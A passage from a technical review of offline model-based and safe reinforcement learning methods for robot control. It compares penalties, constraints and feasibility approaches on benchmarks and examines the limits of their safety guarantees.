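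Yu and colleagues prove the theorem for an ideal u, but in their experiments they use the variance predicted by the learned models as a heuristic. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) also describes the penalties used in practice as ensemble-based heuristics that replace the true error bound. Experiments have to show whether these heuristics track the error. If they don't, the search favours pairs where the model is optimistic and the penalty is too low, and so exploits the errors in u as well.

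Even a valid bound on average return gives little information about rare accidents. If an accident subtracts 100 points and happens once in 10,000 episodes, it lowers the average return by 0.01, and a slightly faster policy can make up for that. The previous section's bound on accident risk applies here too, with u in place of the unknown model error. To keep that risk low, a designer would have to limit the sum of u over the model's rollouts, because maximising penalised reward doesn't keep the sum small.

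### MOReL, COMBO and RAMBO

MOReL, a method by Kidambi and colleagues, divides state-action pairs into two groups instead of giving each pair its own penalty. A pair is known if engineers can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α, and unknown otherwise. MOReL changes the model so that every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at each step. It then trains a policy in the changed model.

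The theorem sets κ to R, the largest loss possible in one real step, so no real outcome can be worse than HALT. For any policy, the return in the changed model can exceed the real return by at most

2γRα/(1 − γ)²,

plus a term for errors in the distribution of starting states. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.1%, this comes to 19.8, on a scale from −100 to 100. The allowance is large because small errors can affect many later rewards. For safety, engineers can count HALT as an accident. The real risk over T steps is then at most the predicted chance of reaching HALT or an unsafe state, plus Tα. With α = 0.1%, that adds 5 percentage points over 50 steps.

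The practical version doesn't establish α. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it fits several models and treats a state-action pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant whose set of known pairs is easier to construct than the original's.

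HALT also exists only in the model. Training makes the policy less likely to reach an unknown state-action pair, but a deployed robot that reaches one won't stop unless engineers have it run the same test before each action and give it a backup policy.

Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to states the data covers. This can increase reward, but it is a drawback for safety because enough predicted reward can outweigh any finite penalty. MOReL penalizes leaving the data much more heavily, though a policy may still accept a small chance of HALT if the alternative earns little reward.

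A recent method ends its rollouts at unreliable state-action pairs and gives no further reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to planning with a MOReL-style halt state whose reward is zero. Zero is a pessimistic value only if ordinary rewards aren't negative. If every step has a negative reward, as when a robot is penalized for using time or energy, ending the rollout early can raise the policy's predicted return.

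*COMBO* (2021) trains a function Q(s,a), which predicts the return after taking action a in state s. It lowers Q for state-action pairs that the model generates and raises it for pairs in the log, so it doesn't need to estimate the model's error. This makes a policy that maximises Q less likely to leave the data. The paper claims a guarantee of "safe policy improvement", which in offline reinforcement learning means that the new policy earns at least about as much reward as the behaviour policy, not that it avoids accidents. It also leaves open how to choose the strength of the correction to Q from logged data alone.

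*RAMBO-RL* (2022) treats training as a game between the policy and the model. It updates the policy to increase predicted return, and the model to reduce that return while still fitting the log. In the two-world example, the model can change its prediction for the untried action to the unsafe state without fitting the log any worse, but training pushes it to do so only if that state has a low reward. If the reward measures speed and ignores damage, the model that gives the lowest predicted return may still predict no damage.

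These methods are no longer state of the art and now serve as baselines. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports average scores on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark of logged control tasks where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO averaged 70.3, COMBO 66.8 and RAMBO 68.9. The best conservative method, a newer one called VIPO, averaged 83.6.

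### The edge-of-reach problem

If model error were the main obstacle, these methods should do better with a better model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so every dynamics penalty becomes zero and all methods that rely on one become the same algorithm. They ran it on nine D4RL datasets, three for each of three simulated robots, and the table shows the average for each robot. MOBILE is a later method that penalises uncertainty about the dynamics, and RAVL is the fix that Sims and colleagues propose.

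| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With a perfect model, scores fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets and by 31% on a sixth. Sims and colleagues say that the existing methods "completely fail", which is too strong for HalfCheetah, where scores barely changed on two of the three datasets. The collapse on Walker2d is still striking, because the model had no errors to exploit.

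The cause is the length of the rollouts. To limit compounding error, these methods start from logged states and run the model for only k steps, where k is much smaller than a full episode. They then train Q with the update

Q(s,a) ← r + γQ(s',π(s')),

where π(s') is the policy's action in the next state. Suppose the agent can reach some state on step k but no earlier, whatever it does. This state appears in the training data as s' and never as s, so the update uses its value but never corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. If the untrained value happens to be too high, the policy learns to head for that state, and the overestimate spreads to the states before it.

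The same failure occurred in a simple world where a point moves around a plane, when the policy was trained on 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. Performance improved at first, but after about 25 rounds of training the policy began to move toward places it had never tried. By the end it headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. The policy learned successfully when the researchers supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training.

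There is also evidence that the same thing happens with learned models on D4RL. Exaggerated rewards could explain the estimated values only if the model predicted rewards of around 100 million, but its predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones.

RAVL removes the dynamics penalty, trains several Q functions and uses their lowest value estimate at the next state. The functions disagree most at states whose values were never trained, so taking the minimum lowers the estimates there. RAVL kept its performance with the true dynamics, as the table shows.

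Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties worked largely by accident. Uncertainty about the dynamics tends to be higher far from the log, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so a penalty meant to address dynamics errors also lowered the overestimated values of those states. They add that learned models on D4RL are very accurate and that dynamics error may matter more elsewhere. Still, a good benchmark score for a pessimistic method is weak evidence that its penalty detects wrong predictions.

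A safety value learned from short imagined rollouts, like the one in Nakamura and colleagues' latent filter, could have a similar flaw. In the reachability equation, V can't exceed the present safety margin, so it can't grow without limit. But an untrained value at the end of a rollout could still make a state look safe when failure has become unavoidable. Sims and colleagues did not test safety values.

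### The case against explicit conservatism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* argues that pessimism makes an agent miss useful opportunities, and proposes a Bayesian alternative. Many models are compatible with the log, and the agent maximises its average return over them instead of preparing for the worst one. It also remembers what has happened during the episode, so it can find out which model is right and adapt.

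The paper illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the log contains no plays of the second. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays the first. A Bayesian agent tries the second for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. Compared with always playing the first machine, the Bayesian agent loses a little over 100 plays if the second is worse and gains much more if the second is clearly better.

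This argument assumes that the agent can learn from a bad result. If the second machine destroys the robot, the agent gets no further trials. It would take that risk whenever the average gain over its models exceeded the average loss. A log with no trials of the action can't determine how many of those models should predict destruction.

The practical algorithm, NEUBAY, fits 100 models and chooses one at random for each rollout. The rollout continues until the models' disagreement exceeds its highest value on the logged data. On most benchmark tasks, rollouts lasted several hundred steps. Long rollouts accumulate more model error, but they reduce the influence of the untrained value at the end. With γ = 0.99, that value has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps and less than 0.01 after 500.

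Stopping earlier made the results much worse, even though it seems more careful. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement on the logged data reduced the average D4RL locomotion score from 80.1 to 22.5 and made the estimated values far too high. This supports Sims and colleagues' explanation.

Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY set seven new records, three of them statistically significant, but its average was below that of the best model-based competitor on all four benchmarks:

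| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best model-based competitor |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robotic arm handling objects (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, a legged robot in a maze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The algorithm did comparatively well when the logged behaviour was poor or covered a moderate range of actions. On 15 datasets with competent behaviour and narrow coverage, it was among the best methods on only three. On one of these, from the Hopper robot, adding an uncertainty penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. Penalties don't always help, though. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY had any success, even a small penalty reduced the average score from 43.2 to 5.0.

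Logs from careful drivers or trained operators would probably have narrow coverage and show competent behaviour, so NEUBAY's failures on such data matter more for safety than its record scores. The paper suggests restoring uncertainty penalties in safety-critical domains. NEUBAY already has some caution built in, since it stops relying on a rollout when its models disagree, but this works only if disagreement is a good sign of model error.

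None of these scores shows that a method excludes rare harm. They measure average reward in simulated tasks, and NEUBAY's come from 20 test episodes for each of six training runs. Even if all 120 episodes had been free of accidents, the true accident rate could have been as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence. The NEUBAY researchers also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice for the methods they compare. An engineer with only a log can't do this, and testing settings on a real robot would expose it to the policies that fail.

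### Penalties based on the density of the data

Another way to keep a policy near the log is to estimate how common each prediction is in the data. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, fit a density p to pairs of an action and the state that followed it. Their method, GORMPO, then subtracts λu from the predicted reward, with

u = tanh(max(τ − log p(ŝ',a), 0)),

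where ŝ' is the predicted next state and τ is a threshold chosen on held-out data. The penalty is zero for common pairs and rises towards one for rare ones.

They prove a lower bound on the real return, similar to MOPO's but with extra terms for errors in the density and in the predicted reward. The key assumption is that the model's error at any state-action pair is at most a constant times that pair's average density penalty, plus a fixed remainder. This assumption can't be confirmed from a log for actions the log doesn't contain.

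The penalty can also miss errors because it depends on the action and the predicted next state, but not on the state where the agent starts. The first section described a model that wrongly predicted a jump from a failure state to a safe one. The penalty for such a prediction can be zero if the action and the predicted state are both common in the log.

Tumay and colleagues tested the method on D4RL data after removing 22% to 27.5% of the samples, all from a region they designated unsafe. On HalfCheetah, the best density penalty raised the score of an unprotected model-based method from 63.7 to 89.9. On Hopper and Walker2d, the same method scored below 5 without the penalty and still below 15 with the best one. Adding the penalty to MOBILE raised its Hopper score from 95.2 to 113.0. But each setting had only three training runs, and MOBILE's scores varied so much that one poor run could explain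 the difference.

Density models that were better at distinguishing logged data from copies with added noise didn't always produce better policies. A diffusion model did worst at this on the Hopper data but produced some of the best Hopper policies. The researchers suggest that it assigned a low likelihood to nearly everything, so the penalty stayed close to its maximum and kept the policy near the data.

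The opposite happened in a medical test, where the task was to reduce a heart pump's support while keeping the patient stable. Two of the five density models gave a penalty of zero throughout training, so they offered no protection against unfamiliar predictions. No single method was best on reward, successful reduction of support and steadiness of the pump setting. All of these results come from simulated patients, and Tumay and colleagues say the results don't establish clinical safety.

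### Constrained planning in a learned model

A penalty on reward lets a planner trade safety for speed. A constraint instead requires every step of a plan to satisfy a safety condition, whatever the reward. Younger fits a network to predict the distance to the nearest hazard and subtracts a safety margin of up to half a metre. If h is the result, each planned step must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ 0.95 h(present state),

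so a plan can use up at most 5% of its remaining clearance in one step. A plan that starts with positive clearance therefore keeps it at every step, according to the model.

Younger's planner starts with a plan from a small random search. It replaces the model and the constraint with linear approximations around this plan, solves the simpler problem exactly, and repeats until the plan stops improving. The constraint can therefore guide the search, whereas a sampling planner uses it only to rank plans it has already generated. Younger calls a plan "certified" when the method converges with the constraint satisfied. This means only that, within the learned model, the plan is feasible and no small change would improve it.

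The tests used two simulated tasks in which a small robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, with models fitted to fixed logs. In the main comparison, 21% of the new planner's episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each of two sampling planners given the same computing time. The difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when Younger included all six models trained for that planning horizon. Without a starting plan from random search, the new planner failed in 58% of episodes.

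The learned constraint was quite informative. With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations followed a plan that already failed the constraint in the model. This implies that only about one episode in 100 ended in a violation after a plan that had passed, which is encouraging because the plans came from an extensive search. But the logs contained many violations to learn from, and the robot's sensors measured its distance from hazards directly. A log of careful operators may contain few violations and no direct measurements of hazards.

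The size of the margin mattered more than the choice of planner. On the easier task, violations fell from 57% of episodes with no margin to 7% with half a metre. On the task with more obstacles, they fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at half a metre. At that margin, the planner often found no plan that satisfied the constraint. The system had no backup policy, so it executed a plan the check had rejected.

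## Policies restricted to logged actions, with and without safety costs

The planners and policies described so far can consider any action, and a penalty or constraint has to steer them away from actions the log doesn't support. Another family of offline methods limits the choice to supported actions from the start. If this works, a safety check receives proposals similar to the actions its model was fitted to, so its error in use should be closer to its held-out error. Most of these methods have no world model and learn predicted returns Q(s,a) directly from logged transitions, then choose actions by comparing those returns.

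### Extrapolation error

The standard method, Q-learning, goes through the logged transitions and repeatedly applies the update

Q(s,a) ← r + γ max_a' Q(s',a'),

where r is the reward. The pair (s,a) comes from the log, but the maximum covers every action a', including actions that nobody took in s'. The network has to extrapolate their values. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

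Taking a maximum over estimated values, like a planner's search, favours actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose one logged action in s' is worth 6 and nine unlogged actions are worth 4 each. The network's estimate for each unlogged action is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is too high is 1 − 0.5⁹, or about 99.8%. When one is, the update uses 9 instead of 6, and the policy learns to prefer an action worth 4.

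The mistake then spreads to earlier states. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express this as

ζ_k(s,a) ≤ δ_k(s,a) + γ max_a' E[ζ_{k−1}(s',a')],

where ζ_k is the total error after k rounds of updates and δ_k is the error that round k adds. Training never directly reduces δ_k for unlogged pairs, because the log has no outcomes for them.

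The errors can grow without limit. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, γ is 0.99, and the network's estimate for some unlogged action is always 10% above its estimate for the logged one. Each round then multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 and adds 1. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches about 57,000 after 100 rounds, although no policy's return can exceed 100.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents trained on the same data with the same algorithm, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million transitions recorded from an expert. It soon began to prefer actions the expert didn't take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. An agent learning from a fixed log can't try the actions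 it overrates and discover their real value, as an agent acting in the environment would.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. When Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on expert data for the HalfCheetah robot, its estimated values were enormous but its real returns were negative, and adding data didn't close the gap.

### Keeping the policy close to the log

Fujimoto and colleagues' solution was batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ. It trains a generative model G to produce actions like those in the log for a given state. The policy draws candidates a_1, …, a_n from G(s), adjusts each one slightly with a learned correction ξ, and executes the candidate with the highest value of

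Q(s, a_i + ξ(s,a_i)).

They prove that a simpler version for finite environments without randomness earns at least as much reward as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. This guarantee covers only reward, so if the behaviour policy regularly causes accidents, the new policy can too.

Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ stays too close to the behaviour policy's frequencies. If the operators chose their actions almost at random, the learned policy would also act almost at random, even if the log showed which action was best. Their method, BEAR, restricts the policy only to actions that the behaviour policy β takes often enough:

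π(a|s) = 0 wherever β(a|s) < ε.

The policy may choose freely among the remaining actions, and can always take one that operators chose only 10% of the time. A low ε admits actions whose values are poorly known, and a high ε may exclude the best action. BEAR can't apply this rule exactly because nobody knows β. It draws actions x from the log and y from the policy, and limits the difference between them as measured by

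MMD² = mean k(x,x') − 2 mean k(x,y) + mean k(y,y'),

where k scores how similar two actions are. The practical method therefore only approximates the threshold.

In 2021 Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu proposed a simpler method, TD3+BC. For each logged state and action, it trains the policy to maximise

λQ(s,π(s)) − |π(s) − a|²,

where λ sets the weight of the predicted return. At the best compromise for a single logged action, the policy moves away from a by λ/2 times the slope of Q. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* derives this result for a similar objective, and notes that it describes the training target, not the actions a deployed policy will take. If extrapolation error makes Q very steep, the target can also lie far from the logged action.

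Squared distance has a further weakness when operators disagree. If half of them steer 20 degrees left around a post and half steer 20 degrees right, the action with the smallest average squared distance from theirs is to drive straight into the post. Methods that generate several candidate actions, such as BCQ, can represent both choices without averaging them.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the offline methods of the time did not outperform the behaviour policy when all the data came from that one policy.

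### Lower values for unlogged actions, or none at all

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar and others proposed in 2020, lets the policy choose any action but lowers the values of actions that it takes more often than the log does. It minimises

α(E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_log[Q(s,a)]) + ½E_log[(Q(s,a) − y)²],

where both averages use logged states, E_π uses the policy's actions and E_log uses the logged ones. The target y is the reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. If Q is a table with a separate entry for each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives

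Q(s,a) = y − α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1).

With α = 1, an action's value falls by 9 if the policy takes it 50% of the time and the operators took it 5% of the time. Its value rises by 0.75 if the policy takes it 20% of the time and the operators took it 80% of the time. If the operators never took an action, its value in the table falls without limit as long as the policy uses it. COMBO, from the previous section, applies the same idea to state–action pairs that a world model generates.

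Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, which Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues published in 2022, never asks for the value of an unlogged action during value learning. It trains a separate function V(s) to be close to the values of the best logged actions, by minimising the average of

|ω − 1(u < 0)|u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s),

over logged pairs. The term 1(u < 0) is 1 if V is too high for that action and 0 otherwise. The update for Q then uses V instead of a maximum:

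Q(s,a) ← r + γV(s').

With ω = 0.9, the loss gives nine times as much weight to actions better than V as to actions worse than V. If half the logged actions in a state are worth 10 and half are worth 0, V settles at 9, compared with an average of 5. If only 10% are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, V settles at 5. A good action that operators rarely took therefore raises V less than one they took often, unless ω is very close to 1.

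A common way to turn these values into a policy is to imitate the logged actions, weighting each by e^{A/τ}. Here A = Q − V, and τ sets how strongly the policy prefers good actions. If A is too high by 3τ, the action gets about 20 times the weight it should. Because the policy is a neural network, it may still produce an action in an unfamiliar state that nobody took there.

### From supported actions to supported states

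A policy can take a supported action at every step and still reach a state that the log barely covers. The inspection robot's plan, for example, combined five well-supported settings into a sequence that probably wasn't in the log. If each supported action also moves a system further from its usual course, the log may contain nothing about what to do in the state it reaches.

In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (AAAI 2026), Jiang, Jiang and Tan train the policy to return to familiar states. They add random noise to logged states to imitate unfamiliar ones, predict where each action would lead, and reward actions whose predicted next state is common in the log. On 15 locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark, their method averaged 89.0, compared with 86.2 for the best earlier method they tested and 67.4 for CQL. On six maze datasets, it scored 68.6, almost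 the same as the best earlier method's 68.5.

The correction depends on predictions from states outside the log, where the model is least reliable. The paper also calls regions with a lot of data "safe", but its scores measure reward, not whether those regions are free of hazards.

### Common actions can be harmful and rare ones can save

Suppose a delivery robot's log contains 10,000 approaches to a road crossing. On 20% of them, the operator drove across without stopping, and 40 of these 2,000 crossings ended in a collision. In 41 cases, a fast car appeared when the robot was already on the road. The operator drove on and collided with the car in 40 of these cases, and reversed and escaped in the other.

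A rule that allows every action taken at least 5% of the time permits crossing without stopping. Once the robot is on the road with a car coming, the rule permits driving on, which 98% of operators did, and forbids reversing, which 2% did. The 2,000 examples of crossing without stopping show fairly precisely that about 2% end in a collision, but the rule doesn't use that information.

A policy that copies the operators exactly will have about 40 collisions per 10,000 approaches, as they did. If crossing without stopping saves time, a policy that maximises reward within the rule may do it every time, which would cause about 200 collisions, five times as many. In any one state, a threshold of ε allows a policy to take an action up to 1/ε times as often as the operators did, so a policy can stay within the log's support and still be riskier than the operators.

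Support still matters, because without it nobody can estimate the 2% from the log. But avoiding the collisions requires a separate signal for harm and a limit on how much harm the policy may cause.

### Average cost and safety at every state

Safe offline reinforcement learning adds a cost c to each transition, often 1 if the system violates a safety rule at that step and 0 otherwise. The usual problem is to maximise expected return subject to

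E[c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T] ≤ κ,

where κ is the cost limit. A common way to solve it subtracts λ times the expected excess over κ from the return. Training increases λ when the cost is above the limit and reduces it when the cost is below.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still fail badly in some episodes. Suppose κ is 10 and a policy has no cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 500 in the other 1%. Its average cost is 5, half the limit. Researchers often test such policies on 60 episodes, 20 for each of three training runs. With 55% probability, none of the 60 contains a failure and the measured cost is zero. If exactly one does, the average is 8.3, still within the limit. The policy therefore passes about 88% of such tests.

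A stricter requirement applies to every state the policy visits. Let h(s) be positive if state s violates the safety rule and zero or negative otherwise. The policy must satisfy

h(s_t) ≤ 0 for every t.

A state is feasible if its reachability value is safe, meaning that some policy can satisfy this requirement from there onwards.

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026 conference presentation) describes a method meant to improve safety without cost data, based on the principle that "safe = in-support". A pretrained sequence model generates many imagined rollouts from the starting state. The method picks a segment that stays among likely states and actions according to a Lyapunov condition, which requires that a measure of distance from the desired region not increase. It then gives the model that segment as an example to continue from.

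Over 12 simulated tasks, this reduced average cost from 1.242 to 1.033, but the failure rate fell only from 89.3% to 87.2%. Giving the model randomly chosen segments reduced the cost to 1.125, so more than half of the improvement may be unrelated to the Lyapunov condition. On one task, average cost fell by a fifth while the failure rate rose from 95% to 100%. These results only weakly support treating familiar behaviour as safe.

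### Penalising costs and learning feasibility

Constraints-penalised Q-learning, or CPQ, which Haoran Xu, Xianyuan Zhan and Xiangyu Zhu published in 2022, learns one function Q_r for reward and another, Q_c, for future cost. It raises Q_c for actions unlike those in the log, so it treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous. The reward update then counts the value of the next action only if that action's predicted cost is acceptable:

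Q_r(s,a) ← r + γE[1(Q_c(s',a') ≤ κ) Q_r(s',a')].

At the road crossing, CPQ could learn from the collisions that driving across without stopping is unsafe, which a pure support rule can't do. But CPQ gives unfamiliar and harmful actions the same kind of score, so Q_c alone doesn't show whether a rare action like reversing is dangerous or merely rare.

FISOR, which Yinan Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, uses the requirement for every state. It first estimates from the log which states are feasible. Let h be −1 for a safe state and a large positive number, such as 25, for a violation. FISOR learns

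Q_h(s,a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s')}.

FISOR learns V_h(s) with a reversed version of IQL's asymmetric loss, which brings it close to the lowest Q_h among the logged actions in s. A state counts as feasible if V_h is zero or less. In feasible states, the policy imitates logged actions that bring high reward and keep the system feasible. In infeasible states, it ignores reward and favours the actions with the smallest predicted violation.

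When the robot is on the road with a car coming, driving on has a Q_h of about 25 and reversing about −1. With 40 examples of driving on, one of reversing and ω = 0.9, V_h is about 20. FISOR would therefore classify the state as infeasible, even though the robot could escape by reversing. This error makes the policy more cautious about entering the road. If the robot is already there, the policy still favours reversing, because reversing has the lowest predicted violation. But if none of the operators had reversed, nothing in the log would lead the policy to favour it.

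*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* proposes a related method, FOCAL. It replaces FISOR's slow diffusion policy with a faster generative model and moves each logged action slightly in the direction that increases reward or, in infeasible states, reduces predicted violation. To act, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward among those that Q_h classifies as safe. If none qualifies, it chooses the candidate with the lowest Q_h.

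FOCAL also samples more narrowly as danger approaches, which favours typical logged actions. This improved results on four test tasks, but it could increase the risk at the crossing, where operators typically drive on. Even if the generator reproduced the operators' frequencies exactly, a set of 16 candidates would include reversing only about a third of the time, and narrower sampling would probably make it less likely to include reversing.

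*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) combines feasibility guidance with IQL's asymmetric loss inside a latent world model. Its value function trains partly on states and actions that the policy generates in the model, so the values no longer depend on logged actions alone, and model errors can affect them again. The method also continues learning in the real environment, which a fixed log doesn't allow.

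### Results on the DSRL benchmark

DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) provides logs of both safe and unsafe behaviour in simulated robot and driving tasks. It scales reward so that 0 is the lowest return of any logged episode and 1 is the highest, and it divides cost by the cost limit. A policy counts as safe if its average scaled cost is at most 1, so DSRL judges even methods that aim for safety at every state by their average cost.

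The FOCAL paper reports results on 26 tasks. The table shows how often each method stayed within the limit and its average reward over all tasks. BCQ-Lag is BCQ with a cost penalty, and CDT is a sequence model that takes a desired reward and cost as input. LSPC imitates logged actions in proportion to their estimated value under a safety constraint.

| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Average reward |
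|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the whole log | 0 of 26 | 0.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 0.60 |
| CDT | 10 | 0.49 |
| CPQ | 12 | 0.09 |
| LSPC | 15 | 0.51 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 0.46 |

Imitation exceeded the limit on every task because it copied the violations in the log. CPQ stayed within the limit on 12 tasks, but its reward on each was zero or negative, no better than the worst logged episode. FISOR was safe on every task but earned about a third less reward than imitation. FOCAL recovered more than half of that loss.

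*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports different results from the FOCAL paper for some of the same methods. On eight tasks with the same cost limit, FISOR exceeded the limit on two. Its cost on one of these, DroneRun, was 2.52, compared with 0.55 in the FOCAL paper. CPQ's cost on another task was 0.20, compared with 10.49 in the FOCAL paper. A method's safety on this benchmark can therefore depend on details of how researchers train it.

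Chemingui and colleagues' own method, O3SRL, keeps the average cost limit and turns the problem into a series of ordinary offline learning problems. It replaces the reward with

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ)

and trains TD3+BC on the log with this new reward. An online optimisation algorithm repeatedly chooses λ from a short list, usually of five values, and adjusts how likely it is to pick each one. "Online" refers to this series of choices, and the method never acts in the environment during training. O3SRL stayed within the limit on all eight tasks with an average reward of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for FISOR. Imitating only the logged episodes that had stayed within the limit succeeded on just one task.

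But a policy's average cost can be safe even when one of its training runs is not. On DroneRun, O3SRL's cost over three training runs had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit. By the same reasoning, one of FOCAL's three runs on CarGoal2 must have had a cost of at least 1.8. The benchmark counts both results as safe, although an engineer who trained only one policy might have got the unsafe one.

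### Logs without violations

FISOR learns which states are infeasible from recorded violations, but a log of careful operators may contain none. If every recorded state is safe, h is −1 throughout the log, and every state appears feasible. The log may still contain states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, if a supervisor stops a robot just before a collision, the last recorded state is safe, even though the robot would have hit the obstacle without help.

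Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, address this with a method called PROCO. It gets its information about harm from a written description of the safety rule, and works as follows:

1. Fit several dynamics models to the log.
2. Give a language model the description of the task and the safety rule, and ask for a cost function that also marks states near a violation as unsafe.
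3. Test this function on up to 100 recorded unsafe examples, all of which it should catch, and on the safe log, where it should mark only a moderate share of states as unsafe. If it fails, ask the language model to revise it.
4. Run the current policy in the dynamics models from logged states, with noise added to its actions, and keep only the rollouts that reach a state marked unsafe.
5. Use these synthetic failures together with the relabelled log to learn Q_h and V_h, then train the policy on the original log.

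When the dynamics models predict different next states, PROCO uses the most dangerous prediction. It uses the model-generated transitions only to learn the safety values. In a test that also used them to learn reward and train the policy, safety remained high but reward fell considerably.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks, and first removed all unsafe data from the logs except 100 examples per task, which they used to check the cost function. They added PROCO to three existing methods, including CAPS, which switches between policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost.

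| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the safe log | 0 of 17 | 0.36 | 4.44 |
| FISOR | 0 | 0.50 | 10.70 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| CAPS | 1 | 0.38 | 4.96 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| LSPC | 2 | 0.38 | 6.99 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 0.19 | 1.44 |

Imitation exceeded the cost limit on every task even though its log contained no violations. FISOR did worse than imitation, with more than ten times the permitted cost, because it optimized reward without any data showing where the danger was. PROCO reduced FISOR's cost by 94%, but reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The remaining cost was 0.60 of the limit, which is 10 on these tasks, so PROCO still incurred about six units of cost per episode.

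A mistake in the cost function can undo these gains. If the written rule doesn't mention a hazard, PROCO may treat the states involved as safe and discard the rollouts that reach them. The unsafe examples help only if they include that hazard. If a hazard makes up 1% of violations, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of it. In the researchers' tests, safety was poor when they either skipped the checks on the cost function or didn't ask for extra caution. Using DeepSeek R1 as the language model also produced less safe policies than using o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the cost function is too cautious, the policy gives up reward to avoid harmless states.

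A wrong rollout can miss a danger even when the cost function is right. If every dynamics model predicts that the robot will stop before an obstacle that it would actually hit, the rollout contains no violation and PROCO discards it. Taking the worst prediction helps only if at least one model predicts the danger. One of the paper's theorems assumes that the true next state is always among the predictions, which Xue and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true.

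Another theorem allows for model error. In a simplified case, safe states have h = −1 and unsafe ones h = 1, γ is close to 1, and the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step. If failure is certain t steps later, the theorem's lower limit on Q_h is about

1 − 2tδ.

With an error of 5% per step, this guarantees a positive Q_h, and so a warning, only if the failure is fewer than 10 steps away. This is one reason to mark states near a failure as unsafe too, since a rollout then reaches an unsafe state in fewer steps. Consistent with this limit, longer rollouts in the experiments reduced safety on the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were hard to learn, but made little difference on the velocity tasks, where the models were more accurate.

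Xue and colleagues also prove that adding PROCO won't make a method less safe by underestimating danger, however inaccurate the models are. But this guarantee is only relative to the original method, and FISOR without PROCO was unsafe on all 17 tasks. The proof also covers only safety values at logged states, while the policy may reach states outside the log.

These logs may make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The researchers started with behaviour that had often broken the safety rules and deleted the violations, so the remaining data probably include many trajectories that come close to a violation. Careful operators would keep further away, so rollouts from their logs would need more steps, through states the logs cover less well, to reach a violation.

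## Detecting predictions the data do not support

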